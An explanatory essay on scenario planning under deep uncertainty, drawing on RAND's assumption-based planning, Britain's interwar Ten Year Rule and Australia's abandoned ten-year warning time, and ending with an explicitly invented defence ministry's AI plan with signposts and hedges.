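# Scenario planning under deep uncertainty in defence and AI strategy

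## Deep uncertainty and the vocabulary of planning

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without having to predict it. Planners write several accounts of how events could go, work out how a proposed plan would fare in each, and change the plan where it fares badly. Armed forces were early users because they must order ships, aircraft and missiles many years before anyone knows in which war, if any, they will be used. Officials who plan for artificial intelligence now face much the same problem, except that the technology changes within months.

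Planners in defence and AI strategy both face deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, and how to value those outcomes.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases with calculable odds, such as a fire insurer's losses over thousands of similar houses, and "uncertainty" for the rest. Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, argues that the absence of analogous circumstances defines Knight's uncertainty. A government in the first crisis over a new kind of weapon, for example, has no earlier crises of that kind from which to estimate the odds.

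Deep uncertainty covers more than missing odds, and decision theory gives a convenient way to see how much more. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, starts from a table with one row for each available act, one column for each state the world might turn out to be in, and in each cell the consequence of that act in that state. Given a probability p for every state and a value u for every consequence, orthodox theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility:

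EU(act) = p₁ × u(consequence in state 1) + p₂ × u(consequence in state 2) + …

A poker player can fill in the whole decision table. Under Knight's uncertainty, the probabilities are missing. Under deep uncertainty, the consequences may be missing too, because nobody has a tested model of what each act would lead to, and the parties may disagree about the utilities. In bad cases, they cannot even list the possible states of the world that form the table's columns. Some decision rules work without probabilities, for instance by comparing only the worst consequence of each act, but Helgeson points out that using them still requires an otherwise complete table. Much of the applied work on deep uncertainty is about how to draw up that table in the first place.

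In a 2012 review, *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*, Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit institute that does much of its research for the Pentagon, draws a practical distinction between normal and deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is normal when an analyst can handle it by varying a parameter or assigning soundly based probabilities. It becomes deep when the analyst lacks confidence in the model, the probabilities or the values.

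### Why AI, biology and escalation qualify

Evaluators can measure how an AI model scores on a fixed set of tasks and estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Estimates of how coding uplift affects the overall pace of AI research come from forecasting models, and the people who build them disagree about structure as well as numbers. Some think the supply of computing power sets the pace, while others think the supply of good ideas does. Nobody has observed AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level), or how rival states behave when one of them is about to have it. The parties also disagree about values, since some want to build AGI first and others would prefer that nobody built it soon.

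To assess biological capability, researchers can test what AI models know and run trials in which some people attempt harmless laboratory work with AI and others with ordinary help such as a search engine. The difference between the groups measures biological uplift, the added ability that AI gives a person attempting such work. Researchers can only model the steps from such a trial to a weapon, because testing them would be unethical. They also have to estimate how many people want to do such harm, how many would persist, and whether anyone would notice them, none of which a test of an AI system can measure. The public record contains no mass-casualty biological attack that AI made possible, so researchers have no case against which to check their risk models.

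Evidence about escalation comes from past crises and from the choices that players make in games. Theories of deterrence are models built on that thin evidence. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and no one has observed a crisis between them over AGI. Adversaries also anticipate, as Dowse points out in *Scenario Planning Methodology for Future Conflict*. They study what the defender expects and then do something else, so a forecast can make itself wrong, and each side's reasoning about the other has no natural stopping point. In a review for RAND, Davis argues that deep uncertainty is never more consequential than in crisis decisions. Davis recommends that advisers set out at least two rival accounts of the adversary's intentions early on and routinely add hedges against having misread the adversary altogether.

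### Forecast, scenario and plan

People often confuse forecasts, scenarios and plans, but a military example shows how they differ. Suppose a hostile army might invade an ally, and reinforcements must come by sea and air. A forecast states how likely something is by a given date, such as a 5 per cent chance of invasion before the end of 2030, and anyone can later score its accuracy. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, such as the army attacking two days before the first reinforcements leave port, with the ally's airfields out of action. Planners use it to test plans, and it needs no probability. A plan is a set of commitments, such as buying transports, storing equipment on the ally's territory and training particular brigades.

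A scenario can help planners choose even when it has no probability attached. Davis's review for RAND describes an example from American defence planning in the mid-to-late 1990s. When analysts varied the warning time and the enemy's strength together, instead of studying one standard case, they found that the forces then projected could not cope where warning was short. Adding even a fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would make many more cases manageable, though only in favourable circumstances, such as having effective and responsive allies. The analysts could learn this without knowing how likely a short-warning attack was.

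Helgeson describes the same approach in a civilian example, the reservoirs that supply Boston. Planners usually forecast the climate and then choose a design. They can instead start with a standard, in this case meeting demand in full with 95 per cent reliability, and work backwards to the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would miss it. Climate scientists then have to judge only how likely these "too dry" conditions are, rather than predict the whole future climate. This loses detail, because "too dry" covers both slight and disastrous shortfalls.

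A scenario used in this way has to be specific. Two staffs who both test their plans against "war with North Korea" may be testing against quite different wars. Davis's full specification includes each side's objectives and strategy, the warning time, the size and effectiveness of the forces, the weather, and the assumptions built into the combat model. Dowse lists five tests of a good scenario: it should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, challenging to the organisation's beliefs, and clearly different from the others in the set. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* calls plausibility a great virtue but warns against keeping to the most probable events, because history is full of sequences that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

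Scenario writers often say outright that they are not forecasting. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Bet on the Wrong Horse*, one of a set of five scenarios, combines a weak American economy with aggressive investment in renewable energy, and a notice on it describes it as a hypothetical environment for testing strategic concepts and in no way a forecast. Officials, however, sometimes let a forecast rule out a scenario. Davis (2007) recalls in *Rethinking Defense Planning* that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States planned too little for the stabilisation phase because key policymakers insisted that it would not be an issue.

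### From RAND to Shell and back

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, developed the scenario method in the 1950s for thinking about nuclear war. Scoblic explains Kahn's work as a search for analogies where history had none. The word "scenario" came from theatre and film, where it means a short outline of the plot. France had a separate tradition, which the Oxford Futures Library associates with Gaston Berger. That tradition stayed mostly within the government and the firms it controlled.

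Scenario planning reached business through the Hudson Institute, where Kahn was running exercises for multinational companies by 1967. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Royal Dutch Shell's archives, Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise there that looked ahead to 2000 and examined whether growth could continue indefinitely. It produced two scenarios. The first, which Shell renamed the Belle Epoque, was one of free trade and steady expansion. The second was a "world of internal contradictions", in which producer countries held back supply and Western governments took control of their oil markets. Newland and a colleague sent the first oil-price scenarios to Shell's senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Wack later wrote that the 1972 scenarios had allowed the company to foresee the price rise that followed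 the oil embargo of 1973–74. That claim made the method famous, although *Ghost in a Shell* treats the story as partly myth and finds that Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments and the public.

Defence ministries then took the method back in its commercial form. In the 1980s Peter Ho, a senior official in Singapore's Ministry of Defence, proposed in a paper that the ministry try scenario planning as Shell practised it. *Conversations for the Future* (2011), published by Singapore's Public Service Division, says defence was the natural place to begin because its purchases required it to look ten to fifteen years ahead, much further than most public agencies. The work moved to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. Ho grew uneasy about the method after it failed to anticipate the Asian financial crisis, the attacks of September 11 and the SARS epidemic. Australia also tests its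 forces against scenarios. Its defence scientists have tried to map the full range of conditions in which a given force could succeed at acceptable risk, using six dimensions that include terrain, partners and the threat. Dowse doubts that dimensions drawn up with army officers for land warfare will suit conflicts fought largely through information.

### What a plan should be good at

If planners cannot predict which future will come, they need some other standard for a good plan. Davis proposed aiming for flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness. RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* defines flexible capabilities as suited to different strategic or military purposes, adaptive ones as able to change to fit different circumstances, and robust ones as able to resist or recover from bad events.

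Flexibility concerns changes of mission, and Iraq shows what can happen without it. Around 2000, advanced American military thinking centred on rapid, decisive operations. The forces built on those ideas performed as well in the combat phase of 2003 as their advocates could have hoped. The mission then changed to counter-insurgency. Davis writes that neither the forces nor their doctrine were ready for it, and four years later they were still adjusting.

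Adaptiveness concerns the circumstances in which a force does its job. When American troops in Iraq needed protection from mines and ambushes, the Pentagon was forced to adapt and urgently ordered heavy armoured vehicles of a kind that planners had shunned a few years before. Planners can also pay for adaptiveness in advance. In a study of the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, RAND researchers calculated that competition between manufacturers would have to save 30 per cent to cover its own cost. They advised the Pentagon to stay with one winner for the first production run, but to consider funding a possible rival, because otherwise there might be no one to compete for the next major upgrade of the aircraft's mission equipment.

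A robust force can keep operating through a shock. American forces rely on satellites for navigation, surveillance, command and precision attack, and Davis asks whether they could still operate during a major effort to disable those satellites. In a second sense, which matters more for comparing plans, a robust plan does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is best in few of them. The small, fast-arriving force of the 1990s would have made American plans more robust in this second sense. Some analysts instead rank plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result in some future and the best result that any plan on the list would have had there.

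The case for general preparedness is that, as Davis observes in a review for RAND, each shock on a planner's list looks unlikely but at least one of them is very likely. Twenty independent shocks with a 5 per cent chance each, for example, give a 64 per cent chance that one or more will happen (1 − 0.95²⁰). The case against is that readiness for everything sets no natural limit on spending. Davis concedes that without pressure to choose, such planning can become a search for shortfalls and a request for unlimited funds. There is also pressure in the opposite direction, because budget cutters in the Pentagon and Congress punish managers who admit to holding reserve funds.

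### Revising by the calendar and on a trigger

Governments eventually revisit most strategies, whether or not they planned to. They can do so on a set date or in response to a trigger, when conditions cross a threshold that planners set in advance. Singapore's officials, for example, renewed the national scenarios on a schedule, every three to five years. The review interval is the time between two scheduled reviews of a plan's assumptions.

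RAND's assumption-based planning is a five-step method for finding a plan's load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, and protecting the plan against their failure. The reinforcement plan described earlier, for example, might depend on several days' warning of an attack. A signpost is an observable sign that such an assumption is failing or holding, such as the number of enemy brigades that spend peacetime within a day's march of the border. It becomes a trigger once planners fix a value and tie a decision to it, such as moving the alliance's equipment forward when the number reaches six. Meanwhile, planners can take a shaping action to keep the assumption true, such as negotiating a treaty that obliges both sides to announce large exercises, or a hedging action to prepare for its failure, such as raising the fast-arriving force.

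Davis's review for RAND uses a schematic comparison of two climate policies to show what a trigger can add. The first, a crash programme to cut pollution, does well only where the economy grows fast and energy use gets little cleaner on its own. The second starts with the same programme and adds only a rule, written at the outset, to relax the timetable if costs run too high. It gives reasonable results in almost all the futures considered.

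Triggers work only for changes that planners thought to watch for. A calendar review can pick up the rest, but it may come years after the change, and a date alone gives no reason to change the plan. Both depend on lead time, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. If a new aircraft takes twelve years to enter service and a signpost gives three years' notice, an order triggered by that signpost comes nine years too late. Planners must then either order the aircraft before they have the evidence or tie the trigger to something they can finish in three years, such as enlarging a production line they have already paid to keep open.

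## Britain's Ten Year Rule and Australia's ten-year warning time

Between the world wars, British governments planned their armed forces on the assumption, later known as the Ten Year Rule, that no great war would come for ten years. From 1928 they had to review it annually, and any department could ask for a review sooner. They kept it until March 1932, although it had been false since September 1929, ten years before war began.

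### From a fixed date to a moving one

In August 1919 the Cabinet instructed the services to draw up their spending plans on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war in the next ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. Ministers wanted to help the Chancellor of the Exchequer balance the budget. The size of the forces depended on this assumption, but it was due to expire in August 1929. As that date approached, the services could argue for the money they needed to be ready by then.

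Later governments did not change the instruction. In February 1924 an MP asked whether the new Labour government endorsed it, and the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, replied that his government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction" (Hansard, 1924).

The change of 1928 grew out of a quarrel over the navy's estimates, its yearly request to Parliament for money. The British Cabinet's *The Basis of Navy Estimates* (1928) records a proposal by Winston Churchill, then Chancellor, that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, should first settle the general assumptions for war preparations. A sub-committee would then take up the correspondence between the Treasury and the Admiralty. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the navy's minister, wanted the full Committee to discuss the details before any sub-committee saw them. Churchill probably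 wanted the assumptions settled first because they would largely determine how much the navy needed to spend.

The British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) records three recommendations that the Committee made on 5 July. First, the services should frame their estimates on the assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". Second, the Committee should review this assumption every year by June, before the services drew up their estimates. Third, if changed circumstances made the assumption doubtful, any British department would have a duty to ask for a review at another time, and any Dominion government, such as Australia's, would have a right to. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could say at any one moment that war was impossible for the next ten years. He was overruled, and the ten-year period then restarted each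 day.

The arrangement provided for a yearly review tied to the budget and a way to call an early one, but it had two weaknesses. The prime minister could skip the yearly review, because the Committee's secretary had only to remind him and take his instructions on whether to put the subject on the agenda. The recommendations also named no signposts. They left "doubtful" to the opinion of whoever raised the matter, so a department that asked for a review had to persuade ministers both that something had happened and that it mattered.

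### The review of 1931 and the end of the rule

Ministers did have one informal signpost. In 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had told the Committee that danger signs in Europe would precede any major clash in the Far East. Collier observes in *Disarmament and Rearmament (1930-1938)*, part of the official history of the Second World War, that such signs were present by 1930. In the German election that autumn, extremist parties of the right and left won nearly a third of the votes. The following spring the head of the army, Sir George Milne, told the Committee that "nothing was clearer" than the gradual emergence of a bloc of powers, Italy and the former enemy states, that wanted to revise the peace settlement. The Committee nevertheless reaffirmed the assumption in June 1931.

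The evidence was less one-sided than it looks now. As late as 1931, Milne's own General Staff regarded France as the dominant power and believed its excessive armaments kept Europe tense. Britain was in a financial crisis, much of the public opposed anything that suggested war, and British diplomats were working for a general reduction of armaments, which ministers thought rearmament would undercut. These were reasons for not wanting to spend money on defence, but they had little bearing on whether a war would come within ten years, which was the question the Committee was supposed to review.

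Milne also reported on the state of the army. Ten years earlier, he said, the government's military advisers had accepted the risk of reductions because the Cabinet had decided that a major war was unlikely for a decade. In 1914 the country could mobilise six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in three weeks. By 1931 it could mobilise two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades in three months. This was alarming, but Gibbs, another of the official historians, points out that the weakness mattered much less if a major war really was unlikely for ten years. Milne had shown how unprepared the army would be if war came sooner, but to get the rule cancelled he also needed to show that its assumption was wrong.

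Japan's army began operations in Manchuria in September 1931, and early in 1932 Japan attacked Shanghai, where Britain had large commercial interests. Britain could not act firmly to protect them without risking a war it was not ready to fight. Chamberlain had also expected Britain and the United States to restrain Japan by presenting a united front, but they only made failed attempts at mediation. Within a month of the Shanghai crisis, the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, called on the government to cancel the rule and to start on purely defensive needs without waiting for the disarmament conference at Geneva. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March, three months before the next June review. The provision for early reviews had therefore worked to some extent, but only after Japan had attacked a city that Britain could not defend.

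Dropping the assumption changed the plan very little at first. Collier reports that the government was reluctant to act on the Chiefs' second request while it still hoped for an agreement at Geneva. It approved completing the Singapore naval base by 1936 and set up a committee on coast defence. The main effect on Britain's own defences was the loss of an air squadron, which went to Singapore.

Another scheduled review did some good in 1933, after Hitler had taken power, when the Chiefs of Staff used their annual review of defence policy to describe serious deficiencies in every branch of the forces. According to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935*, the Committee of Imperial Defence then recommended that officials draw up a programme to correct the worst of them. The officials proposed about £71 million of capital spending over five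 years. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, it was not until July 1935 that ministers told their advisers to stop filling gaps in the plans of the 1920s and work out what the country would need by early 1939. The resulting programme became policy in the spring of 1936, four years after the rule ended and three and a half years before the war.

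### Why nobody could prove the rule wrong

Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939. The 1919 version of the assumption, that there would be no great war before August 1929, was therefore correct. The version the Committee stated in July 1928 was also correct, because its ten years ended in July 1938. Every restatement after 3 September 1929 was false, including the reaffirmation of June 1931, eight years and three months before the war, but no one could have known this in 1929 or 1931.

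Planners can test an assumption with a fixed end date when that date arrives, but they renew a rolling ten-year assumption every day, so its end date is always ten years away. Only a great war can refute it outright, and by then it is too late for planners to use the refutation. They can still find evidence that the assumption is becoming doubtful, as Milne did, but they then have to argue about how much doubt is too much, because the rule set no threshold.

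A sign-free year of peace is also weak evidence about the risk of war. Suppose one official puts the chance of a great war at 3 per cent a year and another puts it at 10 per cent. Over ten years, the chances are 26 per cent and 65 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰ and 1 − 0.90¹⁰), so the second official has far more reason to cancel the rule. But a single year of peace is likely on either estimate, with a 97 per cent chance if the first official is right and a 90 per cent chance if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should, after three peaceful years, favour the first by odds of only about five to four. Reviewers who check each year whether anything has gone wrong yet will therefore nearly always uphold the assumption, on very little evidence.

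The moving date also changed what the services could ask for. Under the 1919 version, a dockyard that took four years to build had to be started by August 1925 to be ready when the ten years ran out. Under the 1928 version, the latest safe starting date was always six years away. For anything with a lead time shorter than ten years, the Treasury could accept that the navy needed it and still say, truthfully on the agreed assumption, that it could wait.

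### Cause or record of British weakness?

Historians long treated the rule as the basis of Treasury control over the armed services from 1919 to 1932. The harshest version of this account blamed Churchill. An article from the International Churchill Society (2012) quotes the charge that he disarmed the country between 1925 and 1930 "as nobody has ever disarmed this country before". It also quotes his view as Chancellor that there was not the "slightest chance" of war with Japan in his lifetime.

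In the 1980s the historian John Ferris disputed much of this account. He found that the Treasury had only limited power to cut spending in the early years, that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924, and that it took on its familiar character only between 1924 and 1926. In *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, he dates the Treasury's victory to the end of that period. Later work on Churchill adds that he did not originate the rule in 1919 and can hardly be held responsible for its use after he left the Treasury in 1929.

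Gibbs writes that the plans of the 1920s were still incomplete in 1933 partly because of the rule, partly because of the beliefs about foreign policy that had made the rule acceptable, and partly because money was short even before the Depression made it shorter. The closest thing to a test of the rule's effect is what happened after it ended in March 1932. Ministers delayed for a year and a half and then cut their own advisers' programme by a third, which suggests that the rule mostly reflected what they would have done anyway.

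Even so, the rule did some harm. Milne testified that soldiers who would otherwise have resisted the reductions accepted them because the Cabinet had taken responsibility for the assumption. The 1928 change also removed the rule's expiry date. Without that change, the original ten years would have ended in August 1929 and the Cabinet would have had to decide again what to assume, though it might well have chosen another ten years, with Germany still disarmed and Japan quiet.

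### Australia's ten years of warning

After describing the army in 1931, Gibbs asks whether any government would really get ten years' warning of a war, and whether it would use the time if it did. For decades, Australian defence planning rested on hopeful answers to both questions. Planners assumed that a country preparing a major conventional attack on Australia would need about ten years to do it, and that Australia would notice and could build up its own forces meanwhile. Britain, by contrast, had assumed that the next ten years would be peaceful.

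Unlike the British rule, Australia's ten-year warning time could be shown to be wrong before any war. If countries in the region already have the ships, aircraft and missiles, much of the ten years has gone, whatever their governments intend. The 2020 Defence Strategic Update reached roughly that conclusion. It gave up ten years' warning as a basis for planning, on the grounds that regional forces were growing and could deploy quickly, and that coercion short of war was already under way. Britain had dropped its rule after Japan attacked Shanghai in 1932, whereas Australia acted without a comparable crisis. But the government issued the Update when it saw fit, so Australia, like Britain, dropped its assumption outside any fixed timetable.

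The 2023 Defence Strategic Review confirmed that the ten-year window had closed. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *2024 National Defence Strategy* (2024), it also recommended a new strategy every two years, together with a review of the investment programme that pays for it. The 2024 strategy was the first. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* describes the change as a move away from ad hoc white papers. Britain's annual review was also tied to the budget, but ministers could renew the Ten Year Rule with a line in secret minutes. An Australian government has to publish a new document every two years and give its reasons in it, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to renew an assumption without examining it.

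The second edition, published on 16 April 2026, describes "a more dangerous and unpredictable era", as Defense News' *Australia refines its defense strategy and investment plan* (2026) reports. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026) presents it as building on the foundations of 2024. Those foundations include the loss of the ten-year warning time and the "strategy of denial", which aims to deter conflict and prevent an adversary from coercing Australia. The main change was more funding. A factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists an extra A$53 billion over ten years, which brings the additions from the two editions to A$117 billion. The next edition is due in 2028 under the two-year cycle. The strategy has been revised only once, and that revision kept the same direction, so it is too early to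 tell whether the cycle would catch an assumption that no longer held.

Dropping the ten-year assumption also left planners without a specific warning time. "Less than ten years" could mean eight years or six months, which call for different purchases. The 2023 review responded by setting different work for the periods to 2025, from 2026 to 2030, and from 2031 on. Critics think that planning still does too little for the nearest years. Brown's *Defence strategy downplaying larger threat* (2026) reports that a former chief of the defence force called the 2026 strategy too complacent in the near term. In July the departing chief, Admiral Johnston, also urged faster preparation for the worst case, because the country could no longer count on a decade's warning. In the same remarks, quoted from a newspaper report in MacroBusiness' *Breakthrough! Australia mentions "China"* (2026), he defended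 the plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States. Under the schedule that the three governments announced in 2023, the first of those submarines would arrive in the early 2030s, more than a decade after Australia dropped the ten-year assumption.

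## The US Army and assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for identifying signs that would show a plan is failing and preparing for that failure. Britain did neither under its Ten Year Rule. James Dewar, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleague Morlie Levin began work on the method in 1987 for the US Army, according to Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

### Army 21 and the trouble with trends

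The Army's Training and Doctrine Command was then running Army 21, an exercise to work out how the Army should fight up to thirty years ahead. Its planners gathered data, projected the trends that seemed most important, put together a most likely future with a few variations, and planned for that. *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988) reviewed the main problems with the resulting concept. It suggested that the Army estimate its needs for the next ten to fifteen years and treat anything thirty to forty years off as speculation, useful for comparing several visions of war.

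Dewar, Builder and colleagues argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that planning from trends is reasonable when the most likely future has at least about an even chance of coming true. Few long-range projections meet that standard. If a projected future depends on five independent trends, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

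Until the Cold War ended, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed. An enemy could have overrun the continent, the Europeans could have asked the troops to leave, the American public could have demanded their return, or the threat could have disappeared. They concede that planners would not have picked the last of these as the most plausible. Planners did not need to pick, however, because any one of the four was reason enough to ask what the Army would do without its position in Europe.

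### Finding the assumptions

The RAND team therefore began with the plan instead of the outside world. They defined an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, whether the planners regard it as a judgement or a fact. To find one, they took a commitment in the plan and asked what would have to be true of the world for it to be the right choice. They could learn the most from commitments that chose between real alternatives. An army that stresses attack over defence, for example, must believe something about the wars it will fight. They could learn very little from a promise of high-quality soldiers, since any army would make it.

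For Army 21, Dewar and colleagues analysed AirLand Battle-Future, a September 1990 draft concept for operations up to fifteen years ahead. They read the documents, interviewed its authors at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were stated openly, and the other eight were implicit, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. Its authors also took for granted that the United States would still have a separate army in fifteen years, an assumption that Dewar and colleagues class as suppressed rather than overlooked.

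In 1995 the Army asked RAND to test Force XXI, its concept for the early twenty-first century, and the researchers made this first step more systematic. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, describes how they analysed the Army's documents, largely by looking for sentences containing "will". They separated statements about the world from the Army's intended actions, then tried to link the two with "therefore". An action with no matching statement pointed to an implicit assumption. For example, the Army intended to do more to prevent friendly fire, presumably because it expected the public to tolerate fewer casualties. A statement with no matching action usually meant that the Army had not yet decided what to do.

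This produced 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, which the Army sent to its planners for comment. More than 80 per cent replied. They widely rejected an assumption that Asia would need the most attention, which had entered the document through one person's comment on a draft. They also suggested about three dozen implicit assumptions that RAND had missed, including that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI.

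### Picking out the load-bearing and vulnerable ones

In the second step, planners identify which load-bearing assumptions are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail before the planning horizon, the latest date the plan considers. Army 21's planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, and had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but this assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would operate the same way if it fought a war alone. A failure of its long-range weapons, however, would threaten the whole concept. Dewar and colleagues list nine sample assumptions and judge that only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

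In *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*, Dewar and Levin (1992) used a Delphi exercise to find events 25 to 30 years ahead that could break an assumption. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, see one another's answers, and then answer again. Each participant had to imagine waking after thirty years of sleep, knowing only that no major nuclear war had taken place. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army was now for. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant, without their having to predict any.

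Sixteen people began the exercise and fourteen finished its three rounds. All of them worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on assignment there. The team then matched their questions to the Army's assumptions in discussion, and admitted that it had no systematic procedure for doing so. It carried four assumptions forward:

- The Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability.
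- The United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility.
- AirLand Battle-Future would cover most of the Army's operations.
- American long-range weapons would be effective.

The Training and Doctrine Command then held a three-day workshop where officers explored four imagined worlds. In each, one of these assumptions had failed.

### Signposts, shaping and hedging

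A good signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The workshop found some for the assumption about long-range weapons. If other countries were learning to defeat precision guidance and stealth, they would probably demonstrate the technology before putting it into service, and the usual delay between the two would give the Army a rough timetable. Signposts for the Army's global role were much harder to find. If the United Nations intervened in a conflict instead of the United States, that would be one sign that it was taking over as the world's policeman. But Dewar and colleagues doubt that even three interventions in the next four conflicts would be conclusive, so planners would have to judge from cases as they accumulated.

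When designing shaping actions, planners ask whether they want the assumption to hold and how much control they have over it. The Army wanted its weapons to stay effective and could influence that, so the workshop's main recommendation was to concentrate research on countering the likely countermeasures. The Army had little control over its global role. The participants judged the world in which it had lost that role better than the present one, so they looked for shaping actions that would bring that world about. The method allows this, although planners more often use shaping actions to protect an assumption.

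Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to treat a possible failure as certain and plan again. For a scenario in which the United Nations kept the peace with regional armies, workshop participants divided the US Army into three parts. Three to five divisions would fight abroad, a large reserve would help and train people at home, and the rest of the active force would train the reserves. Few of the participants' ideas required immediate action. Only the steps the Army had to take at once to keep such a reorganisation possible counted as hedging actions.

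To decide when to act, planners estimate the earliest date at which the assumption could fail and subtract the action's lead time. If an assumption looks safe for 25 years and the hedge takes eight, they can wait 17 years. If it looks safe for only 20 years and the hedge takes 20, they need to start now. Planners can wait longer if a signpost will give enough warning, or if they can complete the action quickly after the assumption fails.

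### An invented ministry's AI plan

A hypothetical defence ministry illustrates all five steps. In January 2027 it starts a five-year AI plan with three main commitments. First, it hires 600 software engineers on a contract that runs to the end of 2028, and sets aside nothing before 2029 for supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Second, it spends nearly all its biodefence money on watching other states' weapons programmes. Third, it puts its computing into one large data centre because one site is cheaper than two.

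Assumption-based planning needs a plan that commits to particular choices. When Dewar and colleagues applied it to an Army list of modernisation projects drawn up without regard to cost, they learned almost nothing, because the list covered nearly anything that could happen. The Army's assumptions became visible only after a limited budget forced it to choose.

The ministry's planners work back from the plan's commitments and find three assumptions: that AI will not run multiweek software projects unaided before 2029, that AI gives untrained people no significant help in laboratory biology, and that a rival will not attack data centres to stop another state's AI lead. Only the first appears in the plan. An engineer finds the third by asking why nobody has budgeted for a second site.

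All three assumptions are load-bearing. If the first fails, the ministry is paying for the wrong workforce, and its adversaries may write attacks faster than 600 people can repair software. If the second fails, it should be watching for individuals as well as governments. If the third fails, it could lose most of its computing in a day. The planners also considered an assumption that most staff would use AI assistants, but dropped it because its failure would change only how much the ministry spends on licences.

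The second and third assumptions have no end date, which was also the flaw in the later version of the Ten Year Rule. The planners therefore set both to expire at the end of 2031, when the plan ends. The officials and all the figures in their register are invented.

| | Software projects | Laboratory biology | Attacks on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | AI will not run projects of two weeks or more unaided before 2029 | AI gives untrained people no significant help before 2032 | No rival attacks data centres to stop another state's AI lead before 2032 |
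| Evidence | For: AI finished only 2 of 20 such projects in the ministry's last test. Against: it finished none a year earlier | For: a trial with volunteers found no clear gain. Against: it used models more than a year old | For: no known attack with this aim. Against: some players in the ministry's crisis games ordered one |
| Signpost and trigger | Projects finished in a quarterly test. At 5 of 20, decide whether to end the contract | Gap between volunteers with and without AI in a yearly trial of harmless tasks. At 20 percentage points, reassess biodefence spending | Public threats, evidence of attack plans, probing of power supplies. Any two within six months, move essential services |
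| Shaping action | Require an engineer to approve every change on ministry networks | Buy only from developers who let outsiders test models for biological risk before release | Propose an agreement with the rival to leave data centres alone |
| Hedging action | Train 40 engineers to supervise AI, and write a six-month break clause into the contract | Pay for spare capacity in public health laboratories | Build a second site able to run essential services |
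| Owner | Chief information officer | Chief scientific adviser | Director of strategic policy |

A list of assumptions would be of limited use by itself. Davis (2012) writes that analysts following the usual good practice show a policymaker the key assumptions, look for an acknowledgement, and then present their results. He considers this inadequate even when the assumptions are reasonable, because the policymaker also needs ways to hedge. He thinks hedging is worth more than the last refinements to a plan for the expected case.

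The software test uses unpublished projects from the ministry's backlog, so that no supplier can prepare a model for them. The biology trial has 75 volunteers in each group. If AI had no effect and about half of each group succeeded, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 percentage points between the groups, so a trigger of 10 points would often give a false alarm. The planners therefore set the trigger at 20 points, although the trial may miss a smaller real effect. They found no clear signpost for an attack on data centres, since a rival might make empty threats or attack without making any.

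Suppose the planners think AI could run multiweek projects by January 2028, and training the supervisors takes 18 months. Training should have started by July 2026, before the plan began, so it has to start at once. Ending the contract takes only six months, and the planners expect at least nine months' notice from the quarterly test, so that decision can wait for its trigger. Expanding the laboratories would take two years, and building the second site would take one. The planners can't rely on either signpost for that much warning, so the ministry must consider starting both now.

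Each assumption has one owner, but another body can monitor it. The intelligence service, for example, is better placed than the director of strategic policy to notice preparations for an attack. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to find a suitable body to monitor each signpost and to check that it can do so.

They also warn that a hedging action can undo a shaping action. Someone who backs away from a wild animal to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing still would have prevented. Missile batteries around the ministry's data centre might likewise persuade the rival that the ministry expects a fight, just as diplomats are proposing an agreement. A second site would look more like an ordinary precaution against fire or flood.

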